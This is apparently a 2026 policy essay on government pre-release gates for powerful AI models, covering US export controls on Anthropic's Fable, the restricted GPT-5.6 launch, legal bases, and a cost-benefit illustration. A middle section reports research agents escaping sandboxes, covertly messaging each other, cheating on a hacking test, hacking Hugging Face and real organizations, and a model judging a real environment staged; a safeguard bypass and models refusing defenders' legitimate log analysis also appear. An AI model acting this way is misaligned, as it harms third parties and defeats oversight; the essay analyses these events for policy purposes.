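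The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

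The government has not published its evidence, so the public has only Anthropic's account of the technical dispute. If that account is right, the directive took a model off the market for something people could do with models still on sale. Officials could reasonably have worried more about what the bypass implied than about the particular flaws, since only Fable's safeguards keep Mythos-level hacking skills from the public. Anthropic says the technique did not unlock those skills.

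The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a letter dated June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. On June 30 it removed the controls on Fable, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access to it the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear what the government needed to see before lifting the controls.

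Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, report serious bypasses quickly and supply computing power for government research. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *Fable is Back*, quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls. Although the dispute was about one bypass, Anthropic's commitments extend to "future models", and the department may bring back the license requirement if Anthropic breaks them or "should circumstances change".

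Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging such bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A bypass would score higher the further it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, the more kinds of attack it works for, the less effort it needs and the easier it is to find. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Officials could at least cite a published scale when they restrict a model, although the companies writing this one would also be judged by it.

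### GPT-5.6 gets a green light

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (June 25, 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

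OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the most powerful version roughly matched Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. It found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own under the test conditions.

The limited release began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company's participation, while OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" this participation with the government. If Axios is right, officials decided which companies could be customers, which is more than the FDA does when it approves a drug. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best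 tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

After further testing, the administration cleared a broad launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent and said the company had made many changes during the talks. Neither side has published a list of them, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes made the model safer.

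The public got access 13 days after the first partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month before June 26, so the whole process took roughly six weeks, which is very fast compared with drug approval. No rule capped the wait at 13 days, and OpenAI could not have known how long it would be when it agreed to the limits.

### The framework that nobody has published

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It invited technology companies to a meeting about the framework on August 4.

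*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) later reported, citing three anonymous sources, that the review would cover the top models of US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not open-weight models. This has some logic, because open-weight models were still less capable than the best closed ones, and Chinese developers would be unlikely to send their models to the NSA anyway. But if the exemption applies regardless of a model's capabilities, it is misplaced. Published weights can't be recalled, so a review before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones.

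By September, groups on the left and right were jointly calling for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its industry preview. A company that has read the rules can plan its tests and launch dates around them, which gives the largest developers an advantage. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner also lists as unresolved whether a developer in the scheme may share its model with foreign governments. This matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has been testing American models before release.

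Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but that doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the procedure or the names of the officials who decide. Even the threshold could be public, just as a driving school knows how many mistakes fail a learner but not the test route.

On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It will consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which falls in February 2027, and told AI developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*,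 2026). It warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." If developers comply, the government will learn more about models after their release, but the warning does not bind developers as a reporting law would.

### The law behind the June directive

Trump's order does not cite a specific statute, so it cannot compel a developer to submit a model. Only Congress could create an agency to license frontier models, and it has not done so. *Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to require a permit without a law authorizing it.

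The Commerce Department relied on a different power. It never published the June 12 directive, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs an export license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never used the power as broadly as in this directive, which covered every foreign national. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

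As a way to control releases, this power has several gaps:

- It covers foreigners only. Americans lost Fable because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users, and a developer that verified citizenship could have kept serving them.
- Its link to weapons of mass destruction is a stretch for a model that finds software flaws.
- US export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone can download, so the power is of little use once a developer has published a model's weights.

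A developer would still find the directive hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 law from the usual court review of agency action, leaving mainly constitutional claims. The directive had no announced end date and no hearing. The FRONTIER Act would require both for its emergency orders. Anthropic complied, and the department lifted the controls before any court ruled on them.

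In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is set by law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic, which the government had just shut out of its own market, was asking for stronger control over releases than the executive order provides.

OpenAI's case involved even less law. No official is known to have cited any legal power when asking the company to limit GPT-5.6.

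### Is it a license?

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that it really created an involuntary licensing system. On June 26, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license. Saif Khan, a technology adviser to the Biden administration, made much the same point to Politico, calling the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported.

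In August the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the left. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects that one president controls the process in secret. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but no public rule forbids it, and voters might never find out.

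The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic before the export controls. In February the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the export controls. The later request to OpenAI gives their denial some support, because it suggests that officials were reacting to a level of capability and not only to one company.

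CSIS takes almost the opposite view and calls the order "light-touch". Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models for security risks before release, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. This is a fair reading of the order's text, but Ball and the Center for American Progress were judging what officials did in the weeks after Trump signed the order, so both descriptions can be accurate.

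A third view, from an analyst at New York University's Stern School of Business, is that Trump made a good start but didn't go far enough. *Trump Drew the Right Map* argues that hacking is the easiest dangerous capability to test, because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't, so a regulator could base a mandatory review on the NSA's benchmark. A voluntary review can't bind a reckless developer, or one that cooperates now but later changes its mind.

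I would add that the benchmark supplies only half of what a mandatory review needs.

It can identify models that are good at hacking, but a score for hacking skill can't settle the dispute over Fable, which was about whether the safeguards around such a model were good enough.

The White House says the review is voluntary and doesn't license releases. Sacks added that the order was meant only for large jumps in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not for every new version of a model. The wording of Section 3(c) supports the White House. However, OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, which suggests it didn't feel free to go ahead without one.

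For 18 days in June, Anthropic needed a license to give foreign nationals access to Fable. As far as anyone outside the talks knows, OpenAI needed none and could legally have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. But it had just seen its main competitor lose its best product overnight, which made the request very hard to refuse. The scheme is probably best described as a voluntary review backed by a threat. It affects a company's launch plans much as a license requirement would, but the legal position is very different because a developer that agrees to wait has no refusal to appeal in court.

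### What the public can see of the gate

| Part of the gate | In the executive order | In practice, June and July | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Nothing | Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; in effect, the wide release of GPT-5.6 | Whether updates and internal use count |
| Trigger | A classified test of hacking ability | A reported bypass for Anthropic; "Mythos-like" capability for OpenAI | The threshold, and whether open-weight models are exempt |
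| Readiness threshold | None | A new classifier and promises from Anthropic; more tests and unspecified changes from OpenAI | What would be enough next time |
| Who decides | The NSA director decides which models are covered | The Commerce Department for Anthropic; several officials for OpenAI | Who has the final say on a release |
| If the government is late | Not addressed | Both companies waited | Whether a developer may go ahead after 30 days |
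| Duties after release | None | Anthropic's commitments, which Commerce can enforce by restoring controls | The full terms, and whether other developers accepted similar ones |

The missing readiness threshold is the most serious of these gaps, because no company can tell how to comply with the American scheme. India's short-lived permission rule had the same fault. Chinese companies can at least read the pass marks before they apply.

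Suppose a start-up with no contacts in Washington trains a model that is as good at hacking as Mythos. It can ask the government whether the model is covered, but it can't work out the answer in advance. It also doesn't know which safeguards would satisfy officials, or what they would do if it launched on day 31. If the reported exemption is real, the start-up could avoid the review by publishing the weights.

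## The argument for release gates, premise by premise

The case for requiring permission before the release of powerful AI models has five premises:

1. Some of the harms these models can do are severe and hard to reverse.
2. The harm comes through release, so controlling release can prevent it.
3. Tests before release detect enough of the danger.
4. Developers would not hold back enough unaided.
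5. A gate costs less than it saves.

The argument works only if all five premises are at least roughly true. If people could easily undo the harm, a government could wait for it to appear and then act, and if the tests detected nothing, the gate would only cause delay. *Certified Safe* defends most of these premises, and critics have disputed all of them.

### Easy to change early, hard to change late

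In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects only become evident once people build products with it and use them widely.

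CFCs illustrate the Collingridge dilemma. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as refrigerants that were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone layer. By then refrigerators and spray cans all over the world contained them, and production did not end until 2010.

The dilemma may be worse for AI. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that companies keep adding AI to critical infrastructure and other high-stakes fields, where people may notice a problem only after it has done serious harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that when harm spreads quickly through a complex system, a late but well-informed response may no longer work. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can take them back.

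This supports acting early, but it doesn't show that a release gate is the right way to do so. A gate in 1930 would almost certainly have let CFCs through, because nobody knew to test for damage to the ozone layer. Collingridge recommended choices that people could easily correct later, and he did not want to block every technology until someone had proved it safe. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reassesses his work, which other writers cite more often than they engage with. For AI, Collingridge's advice favors staged release and hosted models over published weights. It gives much less support to a single approval that is hard to withdraw.

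Other critics doubt that the harms are as severe as supporters of gates fear. Guha and colleagues recall that in 2010 commentators warned that synthetic biology would soon let amateurs build dangerous germs at home. A later study found that most of these amateurs were still learning the basics. In 2023 researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had helped students with no scientific training identify possible pandemic germs within an hour. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They suggest that controlling laboratories and raw materials may do more good than controlling models.

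It is right to ask what a model adds to the tools people already have, but the answer has changed. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people who had only the internet. The evidence on hacking is even stronger, because in 2026 models broke into the computers of real companies.

### The 2026 escapes happened before release

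The break-ins are strong evidence that AI can do harm, but they are also the best objection to a gate at release, because they all happened during the developers' own tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the larger case. In May and June, the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Their agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), many without internet access. But the agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and found ways to use it to leave each other messages and get onto the internet.

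In July OpenAI gave one of these models a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. The 898 tasks included 198 that the company had never seen any of its models solve. Agents stuck on those tasks searched for solutions elsewhere. They found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online, and used these with previously unknown flaws to take control of Hugging Face servers.

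The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden text by cheating. They had read online that the test also checked whether a model had used the intended method, but OpenAI's version did not.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure led the company to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

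A release gate would not have applied to OpenAI's research model, since the company did not plan to release it. Gates could also make such accidents more likely, because testers switch off many of a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do. A law that requires more tests would therefore create more occasions for an unguarded model to escape.

Supporters of gates can reply that containment failed in these cases, and that the safeguards on public products work better. OpenAI found afterwards that the normal ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. A gate that requires such safeguards could therefore prevent similar harm after release, when far more people can use the model.

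*Certified Safe* would also require permission before training. But a permit probably would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents escaped through flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. Monitoring would probably have helped more. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

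Existing and proposed laws may not cover harm that occurs during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts question whether it covers accidents during testing. In the United States, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the bill. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require companies to report incidents only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI probably would not have had to report the breach.

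The premise that harm comes through release is mostly true of misuse, since a criminal usually needs access to a model. It is much less true of models that escape control, so that risk also requires rules for training and internal tests.

### Detecting danger and acting on it

Tests before release can mislead in the ways described under "Pass marks", but they do find some dangers. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught agents from both companies taking unauthorized actions in tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the highest risk level for hacking in the company's safety framework, and delayed the release.

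Guha and colleagues call general-purpose models "taskless", which makes standards for them hard to write. They also expect a licensing agency's workload to grow, because more models will meet the criteria for a license as training gets cheaper, and developers may have to renew their licenses often. The best reply is to test for a few specific dangers instead of approving the model as a whole, since a tester can find out whether a model can hack into a bank's systems without knowing everything it might be used for.

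The 2026 incidents exposed a weakness that better tests alone won't fix. One team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a server failure on July 5 did not know how significant this was. They had the server rebuilt, and the tests resumed. At Anthropic, the earliest break-in happened in April, but nobody found it until the company went looking in late July. A regulator that saw only the test scores would have learned none of this. It would need to see the transcripts, or at least know who reads them and who can stop a test.

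Researchers worry that a model will recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use. In one of the Claude incidents, Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation and behaved worse. It wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and continued the attack, while an internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

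So tests can detect enough to justify stopping some models, but whether that justifies making every model wait depends on how much would be lost by waiting.

### Would developers hold back anyway?

*Certified Safe* argues that competition leads developers to skimp on safety, because they keep most of the rewards while everyone shares the risks. A developer that delays a release by three months to fix a dangerous fault may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

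But developers do sometimes hold back when no law requires it. Besides delaying Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models over hacking risks.

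Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, instead of waiting for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that nothing guarantees developers will do this, and that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left.

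OpenAI's restraint also came after its agents had hacked another company, and OpenAI alone decided how long the restraint should last. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. A competitor without such monitoring can sell the same service for less, so this kind of caution may not last.

*Certified Safe* notes that US developers already face some liability for negligence. If courts made developers pay for all the damage they caused, they would have good reason to test their models well, and no official would have to approve anything. Liability works best for ordinary harms, such as bad advice to a customer, where the victim knows which product was at fault.

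Liability works badly for disasters. The victims of a cyberattack might never learn which model the attacker used, and even if they did, they would have to prove that its developer had been careless. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 that a company has too little reason to be careful if it can't pay for all the harm it might do, or if it is likely to escape a lawsuit, and both problems apply to AI.

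Insurance could help with the first problem, and insurers might refuse to cover developers that cut corners. However, they have very little experience with AI accidents to base their prices on. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. Coverage limits can also be low compared with the possible damage. American nuclear operators, for example, must join a shared insurance scheme that provides about $16 billion for a single accident.

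The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the premise. Developers will hold back when the danger is obvious and a delay would do them little harm, but the public can't count on them to do so when competitors are close behind.

### Delay, incumbents and the state

Delay is the most obvious drawback of a gate, and the drug lag shows that it can be serious. Critics of AI licensing have focused more on who would benefit from licensing.

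Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licenses would strengthen a few large companies. If thousands of products ran on the same model, one security flaw would affect them all. A job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere. The license holders could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

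Guha and colleagues share the concern about competition. They cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.1 billion, and warn that heavy requirements could amount to a partial ban on smaller AI developers. Strict licensing could also leave outside researchers with fewer open models to examine for faults.

Supporters can reply that a gate for the most expensive models would affect few small companies, because small companies can't afford to train them. This is a good answer as long as the threshold stays near the frontier, but not if officials keep lowering it to catch cheaper models with dangerous abilities.

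Kapoor and Narayanan also think licensing is unenforceable. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 processors for 60 days. As training gets cheaper, they argue, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance of data centers to find unlicensed training. In their view, licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

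Their two main objections are partly in tension, because a rule that nobody can enforce won't do much to protect license holders from competition. Such a rule could still do some damage of both kinds if honest small companies obeyed it and criminals didn't. Their argument about surveillance is aimed at licenses for training. A government that controls only sales doesn't have to find every data center, but it misses models that developers use internally.

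A delay of a few years could be well worthwhile, but only if defenders get early access to the models and use the time to repair their systems.

A gate also gives officials power over companies and their customers. According to Stan, the groups that want the White House to publish its review framework argue that secrecy entrenches the largest developers and leaves everyone else to work without knowing the rules. This objection applies more to secret gates than to gates in general. Published rules, fixed deadlines and a right to appeal would address much of it, but officials would still have some discretion in judging unfamiliar dangers.

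Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief based on the work of Guha and colleagues, favors outside audits with government oversight, along with reports of harmful incidents. These would inform the government without requiring a large new agency. They are a good alternative to release gates when a developer can correct a harm after the first few cases, but if the harm can't be reversed, the first report may come too late.

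### When users turn to foreign models

A gate may also drive people to models that it doesn't cover. Safeguards, rather than a gate, had this effect at Hugging Face. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, the models refused to examine the malicious code because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. 凤凰网's *OpenAI：我们黑了不止一家公司，Anthropic：我也是* (2026) reports that the company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own computers to analyze more than 17,000 log entries.

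Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models had let the company do this without anyone's permission. Delangue also said, in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for every defender to have broad access to AI.

Programs that loosen restrictions for vetted security staff partly solve this problem, provided that a company can get approval before it is attacked. But they don't stop a criminal from downloading a foreign model. Guha and colleagues expect developers abroad to evade an American license, and even an agreement among allies would leave out some countries. If foreign open-weight models are only a few months behind American ones, a gate on American models can delay this kind of misuse only that long.

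A country could still decide that the delay is worthwhile, or that its own developers shouldn't be the first to supply a dangerous tool. But it shouldn't count harm as prevented if another model will soon make the same harm possible.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Whether a gate is worth its cost depends on how these factors combine. Suppose that each new model brings $1 billion of benefits a month, and that a gate delays every model by one month. One model in 100 would cause $500 billion of harm if released. The gate's tests catch half of the dangerous models but also wrongly hold back 10% of the safe ones for another six months.

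Without a gate, the expected harm per model is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Catching half of the dangerous models saves $2.5 billion on average. The cost per model is

$1 billion + (0.99 × 0.10 × 6 × $1 billion) ≈ $1.6 billion.

The gate is therefore worth about $0.9 billion per model. This estimate assumes that models that fail the tests never do the harm. It leaves out the cost of running the tests and the value of any useful work the dangerous models would have done.

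The result changes easily. Each row below the first changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Saved per model | Cost per model | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.5 billion | $1.6 billion | Gains $0.9 billion |
| Tests catch only a fifth of dangerous models | $1.0 billion | $1.6 billion | Loses $0.6 billion |
| Every model waits two months | $2.5 billion | $2.6 billion | Loses $0.1 billion |
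| 40% of the harm happens anyway, through internal use or other models | $1.5 billion | $1.6 billion | Loses $0.1 billion |

With the original delay and error rate, the tests have to catch about 32% of the dangerous models for the gate to break even. If they catch half, the gate breaks even when about one model in 157 is dangerous. Nobody knows the real proportion of dangerous models that accurately, so this kind of calculation can't settle whether a government should have a gate. It is more useful for deciding which improvements matter. For example, shortening the wait from two months to one saves $1 billion per model even if the tests don't improve.

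A larger possible disaster would strengthen the case for the gate. If the harm were $5 trillion instead of $500 billion, even tests that caught only a fifth of the dangerous models would save $10 billion per model. Any dollar figure for human extinction is hard to defend, and people who think extinction is a serious possibility will accept much longer delays than people who don't.

Even a worthwhile gate could be unpopular. In the original example, the tests would correctly stop five of every 1,000 models and wrongly hold back 99. The developers of those 99 would know what they had lost because of the delay, but nobody would see the five disasters the tests had prevented.
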